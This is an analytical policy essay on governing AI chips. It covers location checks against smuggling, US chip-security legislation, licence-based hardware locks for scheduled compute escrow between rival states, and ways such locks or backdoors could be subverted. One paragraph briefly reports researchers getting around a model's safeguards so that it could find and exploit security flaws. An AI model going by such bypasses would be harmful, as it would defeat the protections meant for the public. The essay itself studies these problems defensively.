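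The United States wants this information because of smuggling. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about a study of possible remedies that he and two colleagues carried out at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They compared inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and several ways for a chip to report its position. They tested whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and a check that times a signal between the chip and a trusted server met all four tests.

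The timing method relies on the speed of light, c. If a reply arrives t seconds after the server sent its signal, the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

d ≤ ct/2.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the server, so it cannot be in mainland China. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The reply has to carry the chip's own signature, or another device near the server could answer in its place. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argued for this method over satellite positioning because it is harder to fake, though much less precise.

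CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in every one the timing method found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. They still want inspections to follow up on suspicious results. CSET estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but may not be enough to tell apart two data centres in the same city.

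A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be serving an American company's regional customers or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a fair objection to relying on location alone, but a weaker one to using location to find chips that have left the country they were sold to, which is the subject of the CSET study.

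Nvidia has begun to use such checks. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia did not say when the requirement would take effect.

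Congress may soon make some kind of check compulsory. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chip Security Act that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would have required security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export, and regular check-ins to a server were one option. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Periodic inspections would satisfy this requirement, but Rehman objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare for them.

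Lawmakers then moved to add the bill and two other measures against China to the annual defence bill, as *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three measures needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The final text had not appeared by the next day. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, so exported chips would not need a valid licence to run under it.

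The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has publicly questioned whether even this much is possible. In March 2026 it called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private: "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview with *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, and Foster has an interest in the bill's success. But Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks after the interview, which makes his account easier to believe, at least for Nvidia's own chips. The association also represents companies that may have no comparable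 software.

An authoriser could renew a licence only after the chip has passed a location check. Smuggled chips would then stop working when their licences expired. In an escrow, the check would also give the authoriser a new reason to refuse renewal. A slow network makes a chip look farther away than it is, so a beneficiary could lose the use of chips that had not moved.

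## Scheduling the release of more computing power

A chip that runs on an expiring licence stops working if the authoriser does nothing. But if a leading state has agreed that another state may use more computing power each year, the increase should arrive even if the leader's officials take no further action. The depositor still can't give up expiring licences, because they are the only reliable way to stop a chip from a distance.

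If the signers stop issuing signatures, a chip can stop working, stay at its current computing limit or move to the next higher limit. Most published designs stop the chip or keep it at its current limit, because they are meant to disable smuggled chips or make rivals follow safety rules. An escrow that opens without a further decision needs chips that move to the higher limit.

Suppose a schedule lets the beneficiary use 1,000 chips in the first year and doubles the number every 12 months, until it reaches 16,000 in the fifth year. The depositor delivers all 16,000 chips at the start so that it cannot withhold any later.

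### Signing the licences in advance

In the main version of Petrie's embedded off-switch, the authoriser cannot sign licences in advance, because each one must match a random number that has not been generated yet. Signing a licence for every possible number would take about 3.4 × 10³⁸ signatures for each block. The chip therefore needs new licences from its authoriser for as long as it runs.

With firmware licences, or the counter-based variant of the off-switch, the authoriser can sign every licence before delivery. But if it hands them over openly, it releases all 16,000 chips at once, because a licence sets how much running time a chip gets but not when that time can start.

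A time lock could supply the date. Nobody appears to have proposed this combination, so the following scheme is an inference from how the parts work:

1. The depositor sorts the chips into five batches, one for each year.
2. It signs all the licences that each batch will need until the end of the schedule.
3. It encrypts each later batch's licences to the date of that batch's release and gives the beneficiary the encrypted files.
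4. When a date arrives, the time lock opens and the beneficiary loads the licences.

The amount of data is manageable. The schedule adds up to 31,000 chip-years (a chip-year is one chip running for one year). With firmware licences that last about a week, this takes some 1.6 million small files. The off-switch has 10,000 blocks in each chip, and each block would need a new licence every day, which comes to about 113 billion signatures. At 64 bytes each, they would take up roughly 7 terabytes.

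The chips need no clock, but the schedule is then only as reliable as the time lock. If the network that runs the lock closes in year three, the later batches stay off unless the depositor hands over their licences again. Counting running time also lets an owner save up a chip's allowance by leaving it idle, as Petrie and Aarne warn. This does no harm if the licences cover every hour of the year. But if the schedule rationed hours instead of chips, the beneficiary could save up the hours for one large burst.

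Theft of the licences is less of a problem than theft of the signing key, which would let whoever held it license the chips forever. Each licence works on only one chip, so a thief without the chips gains nothing. The beneficiary could break the time lock and start the later batches early, but it would get only what the depositor had already promised.

The key could also be used for sabotage. Because the serial numbers in Petrie's firmware design can only rise, an intruder with the key could make all the prepared licences unusable by loading one licence with an enormous number into each chip. The depositor could do this too, if its spies could reach the machines. Both sides therefore have some reason to want the key destroyed after the signing, though nobody can prove that no copy survives.

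Destroying the key makes repairs harder. A chip loses the rest of its current allowance whenever the power fails, so the depositor would have to include spare licences. A replacement chip cannot use the broken chip's licences, so the depositor would also have to deliver spare chips with their own licences, which the beneficiary could unlock only when another chip failed. Somebody would have to confirm the failure, which brings back a little discretion.

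### Limits with an end date

A guarantee processor could hold the whole timetable itself, using what Petrie and colleagues call binding commitments, which restrict a chip for a fixed period and then lapse. The depositor would install a series of these before delivery. One would cap clusters (groups of chips working together) at 1,000 chips until the first anniversary, another at 2,000 until the second, and so on. No cap would remain after the last one lapsed.

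Petrie and colleagues had in mind a different use, in which rival states would keep renewing their commitments some time before those commitments expired, so that a state planning to abandon its limits would give the others some warning. Here too, limits end unless somebody acts to keep them.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, ordinary changes to the limits need consensus between the United States and China, so disagreement leaves the limits in place. But the head of the treaty's technical body can make urgent changes, which lapse after thirty days unless both countries approve them. An escrow treaty could apply this second rule to every limit in its schedule, so that each limit would lapse after a set period, longer than thirty days, unless both countries approved it.

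A limit with an end date needs a clock that the owner cannot set forward. The clock must also keep running for years, even when the chip is in storage or the clock's battery fails. If the clock stops, it can resume from where it left off, which delays the release, or take the date from an outside source, which gives whoever supplies the date control over the schedule. Counting chip cycles instead would not work, because a chip that spent four years in a warehouse would still be at the start of its timetable.

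### Rules that can only loosen

Under a ratchet, the rules on a chip can become more permissive but never stricter. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a scenario in which states adopt one after a serious AI incident. The first chips would block all computations above a moderate size, and later updates would add exceptions for work that had proved safe. Owners would not have to worry that a later update would make their chips less useful or force them to report to somebody.

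A ratchet protects the steps a beneficiary has already received, but somebody still has to sign the next one.

Building a ratchet into the chip is harder than letting owners decline updates, because the chip would have to determine whether one set of rules is more permissive than another. Petrie and colleagues think early versions most likely could not restrict the content of future updates at all. Such restrictions would require a precise language for describing rules and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can change. A schedule may need much less. If only one number changes, the chip can accept a new limit only if it is higher than the old one.

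With a ratchet, nobody can force owners to repair faults. An owner will install a repair for a fault that stops its chips by mistake, but it has reason to keep a fault that lets them exceed their limit. Over five years, the remaining faults will therefore tend to favour the beneficiary. Signers also cannot add a new kind of control if they discover a new danger.

Licences signed in advance and limits with an end date have the same weakness. They are meant to stop anyone from intervening later, which also makes it hard to require a repair. The signers could still encourage one by putting it in the same update as the next increase in computing power, or by providing newer models only for chips with the repair installed. But they have much less to offer after the last increase.

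### Updates that several states have to sign

Forced updates get repairs installed, but they bring back the risk that chips will lock because no one issues a new update. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a basic arrangement in which a few major states or blocs must all sign any change to the rules. Each update has a lifetime, perhaps one month for the first versions and three months once the firmware is stable. When it expires, the chip locks unless its owner has installed a newer one.

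Any one signer could then shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign. A state that had secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips would gain the most from doing so. The study proposes letting some of the signers, such as a majority, extend the lifetime of the current update. With three signers, any two could keep the chips running, but two could also still extract concessions from the third by refusing an extension together. More important for an escrow, an extension only preserves the present limit. If the depositor refuses the next step, the other signers can stop the chips from locking but cannot give the beneficiary what it was promised.

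Extensions also create a loophole when an update tightens the rules. A small group of signers could agree to the new version and then secretly extend the old one for use in some of their own data centres. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder but makes ransom easier. The study also suggests keeping each signer's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that the key could not be used to approve two conflicting versions. How this would work in detail is still a research question.

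A fallback ruleset lets the chip keep running if the signers don't send a new update before the last one expires. The chip then follows simpler and stricter rules that nobody can revoke. These might allow small clusters, or particular models that the signers have permanently approved. Petrie and Aarne point out that it is hard to decide how much the fallback should allow, because the signers lose control if it allows too much, and the chip is of little use if it allows too little. Nobody can force owners to repair faults in the fallback.

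An escrow could put the timetable into the fallback rules. While the signers cooperated, they would issue repairs and could allow more computing power than the timetable required. If they stopped, the chips would follow the original dates. This is also an inference. However, a beneficiary that found a fault in the fallback rules could let its update expire on purpose, so the signers could force repairs only while the beneficiary preferred the current rules.

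| Way of writing the schedule | What the next increase needs | If talks collapse | If somebody finds a fault later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences signed in advance | The time lock opens | Increases continue | The owner can ignore the repair |
| Limits with an end date | The chip's clock reaches the date | Increases continue | The owner can ignore the repair |
| Ratchet | A new signature | Chips keep their present limit | The owner can ignore the repair |
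| Periodic signed updates | A new signature, and further ones to keep running | Chips lock, unless enough signers extend or a fallback applies | Signers can force the repair |

### The five-year schedule under strain

Suppose the three signers are the depositor, the beneficiary and a neutral state. All three must sign an increase, and any two can extend an update. If everybody cooperates, the beneficiary gets its 31,000 chip-years under all four designs, and the signers of three-month updates meet about twenty times.

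If the chips are as fast as Nvidia's H100 and run at 40% of their top speed for 90 days, the first year's 1,000 chips could complete a training run of about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a little less than Scher and colleagues' estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The last year's 16,000 chips could complete one of about 5 × 10²⁵.

Suppose the depositor refuses to sign the increase due after 24 months. Licences signed in advance and limits with an end date are unaffected. Under the ratchet, the beneficiary stays at 2,000 chips and gets 9,000 chip-years in total, or 29% of what it was promised. Periodic updates give the same result if the neutral state agrees to each extension. If the neutral state sides with the depositor, the chips lock within three months and the beneficiary gets at most 3,500 chip-years. A fallback that allowed clusters of 16 chips, the largest that Scher and colleagues would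 leave unmonitored, would let the beneficiary run small models but not train a large one.

A refusal around this time is plausible. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower six months behind. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Because both sides keep accumulating chips during the pause, by month 24 it would need only 5.7 months. This leaves the leader less time to respond to cheating, so deterrence takes more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the monitoring is worth its cost to both sides only until month 18.9. Halving its cost extends this to month 31.8.

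Gan's figures depend on assumed values for what each country gains and loses, so the exact month means little. The direction of the effect matters more, because an escrow deliberately increases the follower's computing power. A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Each increase in the follower's computing power therefore gives the depositor more reason to refuse the next.

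A schedule that needs no further signatures would keep releasing computing power even if the agreement broke down. This is an argument for such a schedule, but also a reason for a depositor never to accept one, because the chips would go on strengthening a rival. Plan A is a proposal for a US–Chinese agreement by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. As Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise it, a breakdown would instead lead to the destruction of computing power built after the deal. A depositor would probably demand at least the power to pause a scheduled release for safety reasons.

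Even with full cooperation, some chips may fail before they are released. If 5% fail each year (an invented figure), about 13,000 of the 16,000 will still work when the last step arrives. A limit on cluster size causes no shortage before then, because idle chips can replace broken ones. Licences tied to particular chips prevent such replacements, so every step falls short. For example, the beneficiary would start the fourth year with about 6,900 working chips instead of 8,000. Under a cluster limit, about 3,650 extra chips at the start would cover the expected losses without giving the beneficiary a larger cluster.

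Chips also become outdated. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that chips stop being useful for frontier work 2.7 to 3.9 years after a newer generation appears. If a newer generation appears around the time of delivery, the last step, after four years, will release chips that are no longer useful for that work. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) puts the growth in computing power per dollar at 1.37-fold a year, so the same money would buy about 3.5 times as much computing power by then. The depositor could promise newer chips for the later steps, but it could then refuse to deliver them.

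### What the limit should count

A schedule can limit the number of chips, the size of a cluster or the number of operations in a training run. Chips are the easiest to count, but newer ones perform more operations per second. Scher and colleagues therefore measure capacity in H100-equivalents, each representing a fixed number of operations per second. They also count a training run's operations either in a standard 16-bit format or in the format it actually used, whichever gives the higher figure. Otherwise a developer might reduce its official total by changing the number format.

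A cluster limit restricts how fast a beneficiary can train, but not for how long. Normally, a very long training run makes little sense, because a later one with better chips and methods would overtake it. If the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and spending are h, a and s, the longest worthwhile run in years is

T = 1 / (ln h + ln a + ln s).

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses yearly growth factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5, which limit a worthwhile training run to about 4.5 months. An agreement that slows progress makes longer runs worthwhile, and under strict regulation the paper's limit rises to 740 days. In that time, the 1,000 chips released in the first year could perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, eight times as many as in 90 days.

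Beneficiaries could also divide a training run among several clusters, each within the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects cluster limits to become much less effective as methods for splitting training improve, and recommends using them only alongside controls on total computation.

Counting the operations in each training run is closer to what the parties care about, but it is harder to enforce because the chips have to track work that moves between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, lists on-chip operation counters and hardware-enforced licences among those that still need research and development.

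Any of these limits could fail if the beneficiary has other chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but might miss smaller ones. In the example, every step but the last is below that size.

Any given limit also allows more as algorithms improve. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a fixed number of operations achieves 81 times as much after four years. The example's limit rises 16-fold over the same period, so the beneficiary could do nearly 1,300 times as much with it. A depositor might therefore promise far more than it intends.

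Limits on computing power would slow this drift but probably not stop it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) looks at how much computing power developers needed to discover past improvements. If the trend continues, discovering the median improvement in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s, as many as the beneficiary has in its first year. Scher and colleagues would also restrict the research itself, but a chip cannot enforce that.

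The beneficiary could have the opposite complaint. If the leader's spending on training and its computing power per dollar keep growing at their unregulated rates, its largest training run would grow about 4.8-fold a year, or 530-fold over four years, against 16-fold for the beneficiary. A leader whose run was ten times as large as the beneficiary's at the start would have one about 330 times as large at the end. Other developers might catch up with the beneficiary too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have used more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Permission to train at that scale will be worth less when many developers have already done it.

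The parties could correct for this by tying the limit to the leader's largest training run. But a chip in the beneficiary's data centre cannot measure that run, so somebody would have to sign the new figure each year. If they didn't, the beneficiary would again be stuck at its old limit. The timetable should include a default increase that applies whenever no signed figure arrives. The default would have to be nearly fivefold a year, rather than twofold as in the example, to keep up with a leader growing at the unregulated rate.

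## Getting rival states to trust the same hardware

Any schedule written into AI chips depends on hardware that a company in one of the rival states may have designed. The beneficiary therefore has to worry about a hidden switch that still works after the unlock date, such as an extra circuit that stops the chip when a certain pattern of data passes through it. The depositor has to worry about a hidden way to unlock the chips early. In the embedded off-switch, a random number generator that secretly repeats its numbers would let the owner reuse old licences.

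Petrie and Aarne's design goals for flexHEG cover both dangers. The hardware must not contain backdoors (secret ways in) for surveillance or control, or deliberate flaws that let insiders get around the rules. Third parties must also be able to check that it works as expected. If an agreement limits both sides' chips, the maker's home state could use a backdoor to switch off its rival's chips while using a deliberate flaw to free its own from the limits.

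### Agreeing on a design

The cheapest and quickest option is to review an existing security design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that a commercial design would be good enough. Chip companies hurry their products to market and plan for attackers weaker than a foreign state. They may also tie the security parts so closely to their own processors that other manufacturers could not copy them. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan, which publishes a design for a security chip, avoid most of these problems but have little money.

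Reviewers can still miss a flaw that the designer put there on purpose. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, generates random numbers from published constants. Whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret that made the numbers predictable, and nobody could have told from reading the standard whether they had.

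A suspicious state may therefore insist on a new design that the rivals develop together. Each participant would have to justify its choices to the others, so a strange constant or an unnecessary circuit would attract questions. Aarne and Petrie give no price or timetable for joint development, but it would almost certainly take longer than a review. They think it matters most for the secure enclosure, because engineers can sometimes prove that a program is secure but have no established way to prove that a casing is.

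If states cannot work together, two rival blocs could each supply a processor that follows the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a price of $30,000 for an H100. At that price, the security measures for the 16,000 chips in the five-year schedule would cost $48 million instead of $24 million. An overhead of 10% is more than the 5% that Petrie and Aarne thought buyers would tolerate if regulations demanded it, but less than the 20% buyers might tolerate with high-level support.

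Pairing protects the depositor much better than the beneficiary. An attacker needs a flaw in both processors to unlock the chips early, but a hidden switch in either one can stop the chips by producing an output that doesn't match. Aarne and Petrie argue that each processor would block the other's backdoors, so countries outside both blocs could trust the device unless the blocs colluded. This is true of backdoors that get around the rules, but not of those that shut chips down. A third processor from a neutral state would remove this weakness if the device followed any two that agreed. If it cost as much as each of the others, the overhead would rise to about 15%.

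The part that compares the outputs needs protection too, and neither bloc will want to rely on the other's enclosure. The blocs could put one enclosure inside the other, so that an attacker who knew a secret way through one would still have to get through the second. An extra layer adds cost and makes the chip harder to cool. It is also another place to hide an off-switch, since these enclosures disable the chip when they detect tampering.

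Having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips would be cheaper. A bloc has good reason to make an enclosure strong when its rival will be trying to open it. Aarne and Petrie reject the same arrangement for the guarantee processor, because a flaw in its licence mechanism could let the bloc that built it restrict the other's chips. In an escrow, only the beneficiary's chips are locked, so the depositor would build the enclosures. The beneficiary would then have to keep the depositor away from the chips after delivery, in case the enclosures had a hidden trigger.

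### What an inspector can check in a finished chip

Aarne and Petrie expect states to combine these approaches, because some parts are easier to check afterwards than others. Software is the easiest to check if it is short. Baker and colleagues note that the Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, but some open-source hypervisors (programs that keep jobs on the same computer separate) have only tens of thousands. A security expert they interviewed was confident that, after extensive auditing, such a hypervisor would be suitable even for high-stakes uses.

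Technicians usually have to destroy a chip to check its circuits. They remove its layers one at a time, scan each with an electron microscope and compare the result with the agreed design. The chip industry already does this to investigate failures and in intellectual property disputes.

| Part | Check after manufacture | What could escape the check |
|---|---|---|
| Software and firmware | Compare its hash with that of the agreed version | Malicious firmware that reports a false hash for itself |
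| Guarantee processor | Remove and scan the layers of sample chips | A flaw in the agreed design, or an altered chip outside the sample |
| Secure enclosure | Attack samples and see whether they respond | An attack that nobody thought of trying |
| AI chip | Remove and scan the layers, if the maker discloses the design | A small change among tens of billions of transistors |

Even if the guarantee processor is trustworthy, the AI chip beside it comes from one company. In Petrie and Aarne's preferred layout, all data passes through the guarantee processor, so the depositor can verify the work without trusting the AI chip. The guarantee processor could also filter out a shutdown message from outside, but it could not stop a switch inside the AI chip that counts clock cycles and acts after five years.

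### Watching the factory

A factory could also build something other than the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie propose several layers of oversight, none of which exists yet for AI chips:

1. The machines that make guarantee processors produce only the agreed design, unless a representative of an international body authorises a change.
2. Security cameras and staff from each major bloc watch the production line.
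3. A facility that the manufacturer does not run tests every processor. Random assignment decides which facility gets which processors.
4. Inspectors take a random sample of finished devices, such as one in a thousand. They feed the devices unusual inputs, check that tampering disables them and scan their circuits.
5. Customers receive a random selection of devices, so that nobody can arrange to buy an altered batch.

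An attacker trying to get altered devices through the process would have to tamper with machines that several states are watching, steer the devices to a testing facility under its control and then escape the final sample. Aarne and Petrie think it would be easier to compromise the devices some other way. They also want the process to be public, and would reward authorised groups, including intelligence agencies, for finding ways to defeat it.

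Randomly allocating devices to customers helps less in an escrow, because a manufacturer that makes a special batch for one beneficiary knows where every device is going. The beneficiary would be safer if its chips came from a common pool that also supplied the depositor's own data centres.

### How many devices to inspect

If inspectors examine each device with probability p, the chance that they examine at least one of n altered devices is

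1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 1,000 altered devices and one device in a thousand inspected, this comes to 63%. For a 95% chance, the sampling rate has to be

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003,

or about one device in 334. Tripling the sample therefore cuts the attacker's chance of escaping from 37% to 5%.

An attacker who alters fewer devices is much harder to catch. The next table applies the formula to a delivery of 16,000 chips at $30,000 each, assuming inspection destroys the whole chip.

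| Altered devices | Chance of catching one if inspectors check 1 in 1,000 | Share to inspect for a 95% chance | Chips destroyed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% | 48 | $1.4 million |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3% | 472 | $14 million |
| 10 | 1% | 26% | 4,140 | $124 million |
| 1 | 0.1% | 95% | 15,200 | $456 million |

Sampling works well against a hidden off-switch, because the switch is of little use to the depositor unless most chips have it. If they all do, inspecting a single chip can reveal it. Sampling also works fairly well against large-scale early unlocking, because in the first year of the schedule the beneficiary would need about 1,000 altered chips to double its computing power. But Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model, and no affordable sample will reliably find one device. Sampling therefore protects a depositor much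 less when it offers sealed use of its weights than when it offers computing power.

These figures also assume that inspectors recognise every altered device they examine. If they miss half, inspecting one in a thousand devices gives only a 39% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices, and a 95% chance requires inspecting about one in 167. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up scanning by taking many copies of a chip and scanning a different layer of each. That would find a change made to the whole batch, but could easily miss one made to a few chips.

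Neither side should choose the sample alone. The parties could use a public source of random numbers, such as drand, to pick the serial numbers once the factory has finished the devices.

### Doubts about security inside AI chips

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts for their study, a working paper for the research organisation RAND. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle show on its own whether a state was following an AI agreement. One layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips, one with network taps that record data passing between chips and the other with sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

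They conclude that the layer inside the chips faces severe, unsolved security problems. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. Interviewed experts often recommended a separate region of the chip used only for security, which Nvidia's leading chips lacked. Some products have improved, however. The publicly known ways of breaking into an iPhone now work only on phones that haven't been updated for several years.

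Chip makers can repair some flaws with new firmware, but usually not flaws in the circuits. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By comparison, funders granted $4.1 million for research on flexHEG in 2024. Baker and colleagues also recommend revoking an untrusted designer's authority to sign firmware. In an escrow, this would prevent the manufacturer and the beneficiary from unlocking the chips together, but somebody else would then have to sign firmware repairs.

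Devices outside the chip avoid some of these problems. States can add them to chips already in use, buy them from suppliers they trust and design them purely for security. But a tap on the connections between servers must handle roughly 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it can store only samples. Nobody yet knows how to tell from such data exactly which program ran, and power meters give only approximate results. Baker and colleagues therefore think these devices suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

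Taps and sensors can also hide espionage or sabotage functions, so both sides would have to vet them. But a simple meter with no internet connection is less threatening to a beneficiary than a licence check, because it cannot stop the chips.

For the same reason, a meter cannot replace the lock. If the meter shows that the beneficiary is using 4,000 chips in the second year instead of the permitted 2,000, the depositor still has to decide whether to protest, impose sanctions or withhold something else it promised.

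Baker and colleagues briefly describe a compromise based on chip licences. Some of the inspected state's own chips would approve its licences, and the other side would monitor all communication with those chips. In an escrow, the depositor would see every licence but could not refuse one. The beneficiary would still need well-protected spare approving chips, because sabotage of the originals could cut off its licences.

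### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had developed to comply with US export limits. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reported that Washington had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier. Citing unnamed American AI experts, the regulator said Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely. Nvidia denied its chips had backdoors.

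The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, also mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. The Chip Security Act had made no progress in Congress by then, but the regulator was already using those calls as grounds for suspicion.

The following week, Nvidia published a longer reply in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. In the reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argues that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. Its main historical example is the Clipper chip of 1993, which encrypted messages but gave the US government access through stored copies of the keys, an arrangement called key escrow. Researchers found serious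 flaws in the system, and Nvidia argues that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

The Clipper chip gave access to one government, unlike the hardware in an escrow between states. Rivals who design and inspect a lock together know that it is there. But Nvidia's warning about single points of failure still applies to their lock if one stolen key can unlock every chip or losing one key can stop them all.

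The reply did not settle the matter. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work.

In its 2025 reply, Nvidia defended monitoring software that customers use with their knowledge and consent. In November 2026, it announced location software that will be compulsory for overseas neoclouds, though it is not a kill switch. According to Dille (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, the announcement came as the company expanded its export control and national security programmes, shortly before its chief executive was due to testify to Congress.

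Two days later, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, accused Nvidia of a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. In Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), he says Nvidia's general counsel revealed in an interview that Nvidia had promised not to bring critical technology to the United States, a condition China had set for the purchase of Mellanox. This is Moolenaar's account of the interview, and it doesn't concern backdoors. But Mellanox made networking equipment, including network interface controllers, where Petrie and Aarne would like to put the guarantee processor. Officials in both countries therefore distrust a company whose help a shared lock might need.

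The Chip Security Act would only help officials find smuggled chips. The AI Overwatch Act, which lawmakers want to add to the same defence bill, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. The US government still allows sales of the older H200 case by case.

### Whether anyone would buy a locked chip

Nvidia's argument implies that customers will avoid any chip with a lock, and its experience with the H20 gives this some support. Chinese authorities discouraged use of the chip even though Nvidia denied that anyone could disable it remotely, so they would be unlikely to welcome a lock that the seller admitted to. But China also wants to develop its own chip industry, so fear of backdoors may not have been the authorities' only reason.

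Baker and colleagues argue that verifying how buyers use chips could increase sales. In 2025, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocked harmless uses along with military ones. With verification, it might allow sales that it now forbids. For a buyer facing a ban like the one in the AI Overwatch Act, the alternative to a locked chip would be an older chip or none.

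The H20 dispute also shows that leaving out a lock may not be enough to win trust. Nvidia could only assure China that there was no switch, whereas a published design and joint inspections would let a wary government check for itself. Who controls the lock probably matters more than whether there is one. China objected to the prospect of American control, and might react differently to a lock that nobody could use against it without its own signature. No company has yet offered a chip with such a lock. The most likely buyers are states that cannot get comparable chips elsewhere, and they will have less reason to accept a lock as other suppliers catch up.

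## Deciding whether anyone may stop a release in an emergency

Rivals who trust the same hardware still have to decide whether anyone may stop it from releasing what it holds. An emergency override is a power, fixed in advance, to pause or cancel a scheduled release for safety. The dilemma over whether to include one runs as follows:

1. When the parties seal a model or install a schedule, they do not know what will look dangerous by the release date.
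2. New evidence may appear before then, because the depositor and its customers go on using the same model.
3. Nobody can take back weights that others have copied.
4. So if nobody can stop the release, it may spread a model that its own developer knows to be dangerous.
5. To stop it, somebody has to judge evidence that others cannot fully check.
6. Whoever does the judging may gain from delay, or depend on somebody who does.
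7. So if somebody can stop the release, they may do so for advantage.

Both conclusions can hold for the same escrow, and an episode from June 2026 supports each of them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) relays Anthropic's account that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of its Fable 5 model, which could then find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The US Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and a second model, and lifted them later in the month. No order could have restricted the models this way if an escrow had already released their weights. But the controls applied only to foreign nationals, which is what a foreign beneficiary would fear. Everyone else lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

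### Mistaken delays and mistaken releases

The best argument for an override is that a mistaken stop ends after some weeks or months, while a mistaken release is permanent. A delay also gives people time to prepare, for instance by repairing the software that a model has learned to break into. And a depositor that can never stop a release may refuse to sign. Rosendorff and Milner (2001) make this point about trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*. Most such agreements let a country suspend its obligations for a time, and governments that cannot foresee the pressure they will face at home are more willing to sign if they have that option.

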